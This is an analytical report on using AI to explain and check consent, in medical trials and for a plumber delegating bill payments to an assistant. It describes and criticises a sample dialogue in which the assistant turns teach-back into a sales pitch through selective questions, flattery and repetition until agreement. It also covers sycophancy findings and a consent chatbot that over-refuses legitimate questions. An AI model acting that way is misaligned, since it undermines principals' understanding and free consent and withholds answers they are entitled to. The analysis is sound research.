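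The third trial used a predictive AI rather than a chatbot. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, gave 129 people with severe knee arthritis the same educational material. About half of them also rated their preferences and received a prediction of how a knee replacement would turn out for someone like them. This group scored 68.9 out of 100 for the quality of the decision process, compared with 48.8 for the others. In a later trial with 201 patients, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, found a smaller difference, 84.4 against 71.4. They left out the questionnaire's knowledge items, partly because its 19 questions would have burdened patients, so these scores measure how people decided and not what they knew.

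Prediction could still be useful for delegation. The plumber's decision aid had "not known" in the row for wrong payments, and a model trained on other firms' records might replace that with an estimate. The model would need a lot of data, and its estimate would still be rough. The knee model in the second trial was trained on more than 700,000 operations. Given one patient who benefited and one who didn't, it would assign the higher chance of benefit to the patient who benefited about 77% of the time.

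In the remaining trial, *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), patients never used the chatbot themselves. Doctors shortened the patients' questions to 20 words or fewer, had a colleague type them into ChatGPT, and interpreted the answers. Among the 55 people who completed the study, those in the ChatGPT group were less anxious after giving consent and more satisfied with the education they received. The researchers did not report a knowledge test, and patients answered the only comprehension question on a scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". A patient might be calmer because the answers were clear, or because they left out something worrying.

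### Equal understanding, according to the patients

*Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact* (Ke, 2026) reports a trial in Singapore of PEAR, a chatbot that explains the risks of anaesthesia. Half of the 130 patients used PEAR before the standard consultation, while the others had only the consultation. Afterwards, all of them rated on five-point scales how well they understood the risks, how confident they were in the plan, and how well they could recall and explain the main risks.

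The plan was to count the groups as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for each difference stayed within half a point of zero. All three intervals did, with average differences of −0.03, −0.05 and 0.12 points. The widest interval reached 0.32.

This result shows that adding PEAR to a consultation made little difference to how well patients thought they understood. It doesn't show that PEAR could replace the consultation, because the PEAR group had one too. A test of PEAR alone would compare its users' ratings before they saw a clinician with the other patients' ratings after their consultation. Ke found no significant difference between those ratings either, but that is weaker evidence than a passed equivalence test.

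Since patients rated themselves, the trial does not show whether either group understood the risks. Both groups could have misunderstood the same risk, or one could have known much more than the other without feeling better informed. Even for the third rating, patients only judged how well they could explain the risks, whereas teach-back would have required them to give the explanation.

PEAR cut consultation and paperwork time by 19.3 minutes per patient, and 63% of participants preferred it to traditional education. But clinicians found inaccuracies, all minor or moderate, in the documentation for 16.9% of encounters.

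An error of this kind could do more damage in a mandate. A clinician can correct PEAR's notes before the operation. If the plumber's assistant wrote up its own set-up conversation and wrongly recorded that the plumber had declined a daily limit, it might act on that record for months. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of digital consent, eight of them on AI, and concluded that AI did not yet seem suitable for this work without medical oversight. Models have improved a great deal since the review's search ended in June 2024, but the plumber usually has nobody to provide comparable oversight.

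### What gets lost when an AI simplifies

Chatbots are good at simplifying text when asked. In one study in Dababneh and colleagues' review, simplifying ChatGPT's answers about urology lowered their reading level from grade 12 to grade 7.5 without reducing their quality. In another, simplifying its answers about ear, nose and throat conditions made them 43.6% more readable but lowered their quality score by 11.6%.

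*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean study in which a language model edited consent forms for liver surgery. The model shortened the sentences and improved two measures of readability, but reviewers gave the edited forms lower ratings for their description of risks and for overall impression. These ratings don't show what patients would have understood, but they are a reason not to judge an edited form by its reading grade.

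The tone can change too. Dababneh and colleagues describe a comparison of leaflets about pain medicines in which the AI's versions were harder to read than the originals, more positive and less serious. A cheerful description of a mandate could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead the plumber about how much could go wrong.

Patients can still benefit from AI-written forms. AuntMinnieEurope's *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value* reports on a Turkish-language study in which people who read ChatGPT's forms scored 82.9% on comprehension, compared with 77.3% for those who read the standard forms. The difference was significant overall (P = .04) but not for either of the two procedures separately. People with less education seemed to gain the most.

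A company could let the AI choose the wording of the explanation of a mandate, but not what the explanation covers. Software could check each explanation against the enforced limits and reject any that left one out or didn't say when there was no daily limit.

### Chatbots that take questions

Unlike a form, a chatbot can also respond when something is unclear. In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) built an early example called Rumi for an online survey about social media. Rumi presented the consent form one section at a time, in the same words as the ordinary version, and invited questions. It relied mostly on fixed rules and a database of answers that the researchers had checked.

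The 119 people who used Rumi scored 61% on comprehension, compared with 46% for the 119 who read the form alone. The test was fairly demanding because some questions asked what to do in a particular situation, such as a data breach. Rumi's users asked 449 questions and got answers to 389.

They also spent an average of 7.75 minutes on the consent process, while the others spent 1.24. The improvement may have come from the answers, from seeing the form in small pieces, or from slowing down. Xiao and colleagues tested the chatbot as a whole, so they can't separate these effects. The researchers, rather than Rumi, checked people's understanding, using a questionnaire later. They suggest that a future chatbot could ask questions at the end.

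A chatbot that answers freely may also answer questions it shouldn't. Someone considering a study might ask whether to join, and an encouraging reply could sway a decision that ought to be voluntary. Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, developed a chatbot that bases its answers on approved study documents and declines some questions. They tested it on 100 questions it should refuse and 36 it should answer:

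| Version | Refused when it should | Answered when it should |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | 97% | 69% |
| RESPECT without its filter for off-topic questions | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-4 working directly from the consent document | 90% | 100% |

With its higher refusal rate, RESPECT also refused many legitimate questions. If 90 of every 100 questions from real users were legitimate, RESPECT would refuse about 28 of those 90, and compared with GPT-4 it would prevent less than one inappropriate answer.

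The balance matters for the plumber. An assistant has good reason not to simply say yes if the plumber asks, "Should I connect my account?", but it must answer "How much could it pay out in a day?" with a figure or a plain statement that there is no limit. Giorgi and colleagues noticed that RESPECT avoided giving the exact amount participants would be paid, even when asked directly. A mandate explainer should not do the same, because stating amounts of money is its most important task.

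Five members of the research team rated RESPECT's answers, mostly above 4 out of 5. Giorgi and colleagues call this a first step and say they don't yet know whether good answers lead to better results when actual participants use the system.

### Can software recognise a wrong explanation?

An AI that runs teach-back has to give good answers and also notice when the plumber's explanation is wrong, even if it sounds roughly right. A plumber who says "It can pay my suppliers up to $500" may understand the mandate or may think $500 is the daily maximum. Doctors in the veterans' hospitals may have accepted answers like this, and an agreeable AI might do the same.

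Comparing the plumber's words with a model answer won't solve the problem, because "There is a daily limit" and "There is no daily limit" differ by only one word. Giorgi and colleagues' results illustrate this weakness. They scored answers from RESPECT, and from a deliberately poor version that worked from randomly chosen material, against reference answers. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, gave RESPECT 0.87 and the poor version 0.85. A language model acting as judge separated them much more clearly, with scores of 0.49 and 0.15.

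So a language model can distinguish good answers from bad ones where a similarity score barely can, but this doesn't show how often it would mark an individual answer correctly. To find out, researchers would need to compare its marks with those of careful human markers, preferably on explanations that contain plausible mistakes. In a related task, Anthropic's automatic reviewer sometimes misjudged what a user had consented to.

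The error rate would matter a great deal. Suppose 100 people set up the plumber's assistant, 40 of them misunderstand the daily total, and the AI wrongly rejects 5% of correct explanations:

| Share of wrong explanations the AI catches | People who pass the first time | Of these, people who misunderstand |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61 | 4 (7%) |
| 60% | 73 | 16 (22%) |

With the weaker marker, more than a fifth of the people who pass have misunderstood the mandate, but an AI has told them they understand it. This could be worse than no check, because someone who has just passed has little reason to look at the limits again.

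Ordinary software can mark an answer that is a number or a choice, which avoids this problem. The language model could then explain the mistake and make up a new case. It could also look for unexpected misunderstandings in free-text answers, but those answers alone wouldn't determine whether the plumber had understood.

Marking is also only part of establishing consent. Koliou and colleagues point out that a completed teach-back prompt doesn't by itself establish that a patient is capable of deciding, is acting voluntarily, or has given valid consent. A plumber could explain the mandate perfectly and still be agreeing to it only because a business partner insisted.

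### Would people accept it?

Allen and colleagues consider giving the whole consent conversation to a chatbot, which they call "Consent-GPT". Surgeons often leave this conversation to junior doctors, so it may be fairer to compare the chatbot with a hurried junior doctor than with an ideal surgeon.

Koliou and colleagues describe a randomised British study in which people judged the same consent exchange after being told it involved an AI, a junior doctor or a surgeon. Of those told it involved an AI, 87.6% considered the consent valid, but satisfaction was only 59.5%, compared with more than 93% for either kind of doctor. Since the exchange was the same, the gap must come from how people felt about who was conducting it. They may want a person to take responsibility, or may doubt that an AI would notice if a patient was frightened.

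In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent* (2024), Koliou and colleagues simulated a consultation with ChatGPT before an operation to remove the tonsils. They found that 86% of participants thought the information was clear, but only 42% felt reassured about the security of their data. The plumber has a stronger reason to ask about data security, because the assistant will read the firm's mail long after the explanation is over.

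Giorgi and colleagues also cite Allen and colleagues on a problem for the committees that approve medical research. A committee can read a consent form before anyone signs it, but it can't read a chatbot's answers in advance because the chatbot composes them as it goes. Tighter restrictions on what the chatbot may write can make it less useful in conversation. Koliou and colleagues add that the same system may answer differently when someone repeats or rephrases a question. Two plumbers could therefore agree to identical settings after hearing different explanations of them.

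### When the AI explains its own mandate

In all these studies, the AI explained something that other people would do. ChatGPT could describe an angiogram, but a cardiologist would perform it. The plumber's assistant would explain what it may do itself, and consent would give it access to the bank account.

Surgeons have the same conflict of interest when they explain an operation they hope to perform, though they have professional duties and can lose their licence. An AI's double role also creates a problem unrelated to motives, because the same misreading can affect the explanation, the check and the work.

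Suppose the assistant treats anyone who sends an invoice as a supplier. It tells the plumber that it will pay "your suppliers". The plumber, thinking of four local firms, explains back that it will pay "my suppliers", and the assistant marks the answer correct even though the two understand the mandate differently. A technician might have asked which firms the plumber meant, but the assistant detects no discrepancy to ask about.

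An assistant can also be wrong about what it will do. A surgeon who promises to ask before removing a second organ knows what that promise means and can keep it. But an honest, clear explanation of Claude's email tool would still have been false if it had relied on the tool's "Needs approval" label.

Teach-back for delegation should therefore run in both directions. After explaining the mandate, the plumber could ask the assistant, "A firm I've never used sends a bill for $480. What do you do?" If it says it would pay, the plumber has found the disagreement about suppliers before the assistant spends any money. An answer that it would ask first is only a prediction, so the company could let the plumber send the same bill through a practice account with no money in it and see what happens.

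The trials of ChatGPT, PEAR and Rumi don't show how well people would understand a mandate explained by the AI it authorises. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to an explanation from that AI, an explanation from a separate AI, or the 50-word text from the discussion of plain forms. Everyone would then answer the questions about the daily total and the fake invoice, and markers who didn't know which explanation each person had received would score the answers. The researchers should also count how many people in each group keep the task rather than hand it over. If the authorised AI's explanation led to the same scores as the others but many more handovers, it would have changed people's decisions without improving their understanding.

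## How does checking someone's understanding turn into persuading them?

Even if it never lies, an AI that explains its own mandate could get more people to hand over a task without helping more of them understand it. A conversation meant to check the plumber's understanding also gives the assistant many chances to influence the plumber's decision, and some of that influence can look like good teaching.

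### Informing, persuading and manipulating

- **Informing** means giving people what they need to decide, without trying to bring about a particular decision. It has worked if they understand, even if they say no.
- **Persuading** means trying to get people to believe or do a particular thing by giving them reasons. As Simon (2026) puts it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, they can inspect those reasons and reject them.
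- **Manipulating** means trying to change what people believe or do by getting around their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

The account of manipulation comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026). They use "persuasion" more broadly than this section does, to mean any attempt to change a belief or behaviour, so telling the plumber that the $500 limit applies to each payment would count as persuasion. Here it counts as informing, provided the assistant isn't trying to get a yes or a no.

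Akbulut and colleagues also separate the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. The process always wrongs people, even when the outcome isn't bad, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves. A plumber whom the assistant manipulated into a sensible arrangement might lose no money and still not have given real consent.

Persuasion is often fine. An accountant who has watched the plumber pay late fees all year may argue for handing over the bills, and the plumber can weigh the argument. Persuasion is a problem when the party that wants the authority also runs the check. The check is supposed to be evidence that the plumber understood and decided freely. If the same conversation was also used to win the plumber's agreement, passing the check is much weaker evidence.

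### One mandate, explained twice

Suppose the plumber spends three hours a month paying bills. In both versions of the conversation below, the assistant first gives the same facts: the $500 limit per bill, the lack of a daily limit and the $9,800 this could cost, the risk of paying a false bill, the three hours saved, and the plumber's other options.

In the version that informs, the assistant asks the plumber how much it could pay out tomorrow without checking. The plumber says $500. "That's the limit for one bill," the assistant replies. "There's no limit for the day, so twenty bills of $490 would come to $9,800." It then asks what could happen if a stranger sent a false bill for $480. The plumber works out that the assistant could pay it, and doesn't like that. "Yes, and you might not get the money back," the assistant says. "You can add a daily limit, approve each payment, or keep doing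 this yourself, which takes you three hours a month." The plumber wants to think about it. The assistant records that the plumber understands the limits and has not authorised any payments.

Teach-back can become a sales pitch when an AI assistant asks a plumber for permission to pay bills. The assistant asks how much time the plumber would save, and the plumber says three hours a month. "Exactly! And what's the most I can pay on one bill without asking?" The plumber correctly says $500, then asks about false bills. "Let me clear that up," the assistant says. "I might pay one, but $500 is the most you could lose on a single bill, and you'd get three hours back every month. Can you tell me again how it would work?" The plumber explains it correctly but is still unsure. The assistant repeats the limit and the time saved, then asks again. When the plumber says, "OK, fine," the assistant records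 that the plumber has understood and agreed.

Everything the second assistant said about the mandate was true, but the plumber may still believe that $500 is the most the assistant can spend in a day.

### Where the second conversation went wrong

The check began to turn into persuasion when the assistant chose its questions. It had explained everything, but it tested the plumber only on the time saved and the limit per bill, which the plumber already knew. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a warning that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission. Here, the check omitted the daily total.

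Next, the assistant treated a worry as a mistake. A plumber who asks about false bills has understood the mandate fairly well. But teach-back is a procedure for finding and correcting errors, so an AI that sorts every reply into "right" or "needs more explanation" will tend to put reluctance in the second group.

Each correction then came with a reminder of the benefit. By the end, the plumber had heard about the three hours several times and about the $9,800 once.

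The assistant also kept going until the plumber agreed, so the second conversation could end only in a yes, while the first could have ended in a yes, a no or a delay. Even weak pressure adds up when it is repeated until someone agrees. If each extra round leads one in five of those still reluctant to give in, 49% will have agreed after three rounds and 67% after five.

Finally, the assistant recorded a pass as consent, but a person can understand a mandate without authorising it. Anyone who later checks the records, including the company, cannot tell from a single entry reading "understood and agreed" whether the person did both.

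### Why an assistant might learn to sell

A company can end up with the second conversation without planning it. Suppose it tries both scripts on a thousand customers each and keeps the one that leads more people to connect their bank accounts. It will probably keep the second, even if no one there has read a transcript. The count alone doesn't show what the extra customers understood, just as more signatures on a shorter consent form don't show what the extra signers understood.

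Companies have reason to count this way, since they earn more when people use their products more. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that AI models are expensive to run and that usage has grown faster than revenue, which makes advertising and sales commissions attractive.

Training can push in the same direction. Developers commonly ask people which replies they prefer, train a "preference model" to predict their answers, and reward the assistant for replies the model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues note that this can encourage sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. During teach-back, "Exactly!" is more pleasant to hear than a correction such as "That's the limit for one bill."

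Their own test gave a less alarming result. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had a preference model pick the best. The chosen replies took over the user's judgement about as often as unselected replies did. So this kind of training may not make an assistant pushier, but it didn't reliably discourage the behaviour either.

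People's ratings are a poor guide to whether an AI has informed them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Participants rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory.

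### When people ask the AI to decide

Sometimes the pressure comes from the principal. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, users repeatedly asked "what should I do?" or requested messages they could send word for word. Anthropic's summary describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their judgement and says Claude complied instead of turning the question back to them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a user might come to believe something false, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The AI took over moral or personal judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and decisions or actions that depended on the user's values in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind were far more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

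About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for such harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Paying a plumber's bills is probably closer to software, though deciding which supplier to pay later is partly a matter of loyalty.

These figures come from an AI's classification of single conversations, which Sharma and colleagues checked against human ratings. The figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because the researchers couldn't see what users did afterwards.

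Users gave potentially harmful conversations above-average ratings, but the ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's judgement or sent its words, and many of these users expressed regret. People who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still gave high ratings. A plumber who still thinks $500 is the daily maximum would likewise have no complaint about the set-up conversation until the money was gone.

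### How far can a conversation move people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans could change people's minds about British policy issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

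The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and people were bad at telling which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had made things up.

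Open conversation also seems to persuade people much more than covert argument does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

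Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside studies. Both points are less reassuring about consent. A political campaign has to find people who are willing to talk, but someone setting up an assistant has already sat down to talk, and can't skip the conversation if the company makes it part of set-up.

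Persuasion also fades, which protects voters more than principals. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the plumber is persuaded to give the assistant access to the bank account, the plumber's enthusiasm may fade in the same way, but the assistant will still have access.

Holding a view about policy is different from authorising an AI to act, though. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. So the 21 points can't be converted into a number of extra handovers. The plumber also knows more about copper pipe and late invoices than most people know about economic policy, and has more than £1 at stake.

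Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested something closer to delegation. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider took a larger fee from each purchase and the other took a larger share at the end:

payout = (amount paid in − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

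Market growth is the same for both providers, so one always pays more, but this is hard to see. In an invented example, someone pays in $100. The first provider charges $1 and then 10% of the rest, while the second charges $6 and then 4% of the rest. Before market growth, that leaves $89.10 with the first and $90.24 with the second.

Compared with no advice, a chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider, and lowered the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The effects were about as large when people learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers on commission, most of them amateurs, had smaller effects in both directions.

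In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI to push for something. A consent assistant might have no such instruction, but it may still influence people. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. When the researchers dropped the aim of persuading and had the AI just supply facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than when it was trying to persuade. That can be good, since accurate facts ought to change minds. But it also means we can't tell whether an AI informed or persuaded people by counting how many changed their minds.

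The conversational format itself adds influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. A company that replaces a page of terms with a conversational assistant may therefore gain influence over the decision as well as a better way to explain it.

These experiments show that a few minutes of conversation can change a person's choice, even when the choice has a right answer. None of them involved an AI asking for authority over someone's affairs, or a check of whether the person understood.

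### Do people notice?

People mostly don't notice when a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose an e-book, either from search results or with the help of a chatbot. A fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". When sponsored books appeared near the top of the search results, 22.4% of people chose one. When the chatbot tried to sell them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but fewer also noticed bias (14.6%).

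After learning which books were sponsored, people could swap their book for $1. The share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted books. They may have been happy with a book they would not otherwise have picked, or reluctant to admit a mistake, but few people would be as relaxed about losing the money in their bank account.

Researchers call manipulative design "dark patterns", a term that first described tricks such as hidden opt-out buttons. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one containing a dark pattern. Participants readily spotted obvious commercial bias and intrusive questions, but they often missed politeness, flattery and wordiness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. A few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting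 or convenient.

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that sometimes used such patterns. Most also had a tool meant to help them resist, yet 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Participants flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendation 77% of the time, though some of those recommendations may have been worth following anyway. Warnings at the right moment made people less likely to comply, but not more likely to say they had noticed anything.

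Flattery is especially hard to spot in teach-back, because a good teacher also says "exactly" when an answer is right. To detect it, the plumber would have to notice that the assistant praised only the answers that led towards consenting.

### A check can also frighten people

The same steps can also persuade someone to refuse. An assistant could test only the dangers, treat the plumber's enthusiasm as a sign of not having understood, mention the $9,800 after every answer, and stop only when the plumber gives up. A company that fears lawsuits more than it wants customers might end up with that script. The plumber could then lose three hours a month for years, and nobody would record this as a failure of consent.

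If a check of their understanding feels pushy, people may refuse an arrangement that would suit them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain saw persuasive political outreach as less acceptable than non-persuasive outreach, and as a greater threat to their freedom.

Warnings about the AI can also make people less receptive to accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their mistaken beliefs about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the AI was biased against their party made the correction 28% less effective. If the plumber hears mainly that the assistant can't be trusted, they may also doubt its correct statement that there is no daily limit.

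The worst case alone is a poor basis for a decision. The bounded mandate in the decision aid covers 40 payments a month totalling $10,000. If the plumber values an hour at $60, the three hours saved are worth $180. If wrong payments are of average size and the money is never recovered, the expected loss is $10,000 times the error rate. The mandate therefore pays for itself if the assistant makes fewer than 18 wrong payments per 1,000 beyond those the plumber would have made. A careful plumber might still refuse, because the expected loss doesn't reflect how much one large loss can hurt in a bad month. Even three months without a mistake would be compatible with up to 25 errors per 1,000, so the plumber couldn't be sure that the assistant was below 18.

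## How can informing be told apart from persuading, and what keeps them apart?

A pushy check, a frightening one and a good explanation all change how many people say yes, so we can't tell from that number which one they were given. It is more useful to count agreement separately for mandates people have good reason to accept and mandates they have good reason to refuse.

### Counting good and bad mandates separately

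Call a mandate good if it gives principals what they want and can't cost them more than they are prepared to lose, and bad otherwise. An explanation informs people if it leads them to accept good mandates more often and bad ones less often. It persuades them if they accept both more often. Suppose people consider 100 good mandates and 100 bad ones, either with only the written terms or after one of three checks:

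| | Good mandates accepted | Bad mandates accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written terms only | 70 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Check that informs | 80 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Check that persuades | 85 | 70 | 0.5 |
| Check that frightens | 50 | 30 | 0.5 |

Psychologists call the share of good mandates accepted the hit rate, and the share of bad ones accepted the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is how well people tell good from bad, and bias is how readily they say yes to anything. Sensitivity has a standard formula:

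sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Sensitivity is 0 for people who accept good and bad mandates at the same rate. The checks that persuade and frighten change only the bias, not the sensitivity.

Overall accuracy can hide the difference between informing and persuading. Suppose 90 of 100 mandates are good, and people who can't tell good from bad accept 60% of each kind. They decide correctly 58 times, by accepting 54 good mandates and refusing 4 bad ones. If a sales pitch raises their acceptance to 90% of each kind, they decide correctly 82 times, but they still can't tell a good mandate from a bad one.

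Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications. When those two assessments agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. People made slightly more correct decisions because the advice was usually right, but they were no better at spotting when it was wrong.

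A bias towards accepting or rejecting AI advice isn't always a mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that people do best by accepting more advice if the AI is much more accurate than they are, and by rejecting more if it is less accurate. The consequences of each error matter too. A bad mandate could cost the plumber $9,800 in a day, while refusing a good one means a few hours of paperwork, so the plumber has reason to lean towards no. But how far to lean is the plumber's decision, and a company that changes the plumber's leaning during a comprehension check is taking over that decision.

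The test measures only results, so it can miss some manipulation. An AI that knew which mandates were bad could flatter people into refusing exactly those and get a perfect score. Researchers could catch some of this by asking people who refused a bad mandate what was wrong with it.

### When people judge an AI's answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both kinds of acceptance, but for exam answers rather than mandates. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. They chose problems that participants would struggle to check themselves, and paid 25 cents for each correct judgement.

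There were five groups of about 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw an argument that it was right, arguments for and against it, the raw reasoning the AI had produced before answering, or a summary of that reasoning. The sensitivities below follow from the first two columns:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall | Sensitivity |
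|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |

People who saw only an argument for the answer accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, which is the pattern of persuasion. But acceptance of right answers rose much more, so the argument seems to have both persuaded people and informed them a little. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which fits the definition of informing.

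Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. People who saw the raw reasoning judged as many answers correctly as those who saw the two-sided explanation, and people who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw no explanation. They also state that raw reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in their results false trust was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

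In significance tests against each of the other versions, the two-sided version led to more correct judgements than no explanation (p = .032) and fewer accepted wrong answers than the one-sided argument (p = .017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the 12 comparisons on these outcomes. The two-sided version was not clearly better than no explanation at reducing accepted wrong answers (p = .156), and its overall accuracy was not clearly different from that of raw reasoning (p = .933). A simpler calculation, which ignores differences between people and problems, puts its effect on accuracy relative to no explanation between a loss of 2.6 points and a gain of 17.

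The evidence against one-sided explanations is a little stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. People rated the one-sided version helpful 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the two-sided version and 57% for raw reasoning, even though it led them to accept wrong answers most often. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings would therefore have picked the one-sided version.

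### An experiment with bad mandates planted among good ones

Participants in that study risked 25 cents and gave nobody any authority. A trial closer to delegation would recruit people who run small firms and first ask them how much they could afford to lose in a day, which decisions they want to keep, and which records must stay private. Software would then write 12 mandates for each person. Eight would respect that person's answers. The other four would count as bad because each would break one of those answers, for instance by leaving out a daily limit or by letting an email change a supplier's bank details.

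Participants shouldn't know how many are flawed, because someone who expects half to be flawed will read more suspiciously than someone setting up an assistant after work.

The trial could use the same three groups as the comparison of explainers suggested earlier, which were the 50-word text, a check by the assistant that would receive the authority, and a check by a separate AI. It also needs a group whose assistant is instructed to win customers. That assistant should raise acceptance of good and bad mandates alike, and if it doesn't, the test may be too weak to detect persuasion. If the ordinary assistant also raises acceptance of both, it is persuading people without having been told to.

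People could accept, refuse or change each mandate, and repairing a bad mandate would count as refusing the original. Software would then simulate a month under the mandates they had accepted. They would earn a bonus for the hours saved, minus any losses, so refusing everything would also cost them money.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose a check lowers acceptance of bad mandates from 50% to 40%. With about 100 judgements per group, as in the exam study, researchers would detect that drop only about three times in ten. To detect it eight times in ten, they would need about 385 independent judgements per group. If each person judged four bad mandates, that would take just under 100 people per group, or perhaps 150, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

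### Arguments on both sides

The simplest safeguard is to have the assistant argue both for and against the handover, much as the standards for decision aids require balance. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with 192 people, who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could consult an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers.

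Those who read both arguments were not significantly more accurate overall. In an exploratory analysis, they did better on questions where the AI's own answer was wrong. They also moved less towards the AI's answer in general, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant sign that this depended on whether the answer was right. The arguments may have helped people spot errors, or just made them more sceptical of everything the AI told them.

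Two-sided explanations also fail when the case against is generic. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the "against" section listed possible mistakes without finding one. The equivalent for the plumber would be "AI assistants can misread invoices", which is true of every mandate and so doesn't help anyone tell a good one from a bad one. A more useful warning would be "This mandate has no daily limit". Software could require the case against to name any missing limit and the largest possible loss, so that the assistant can't give only vague warnings.

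### A separate checker

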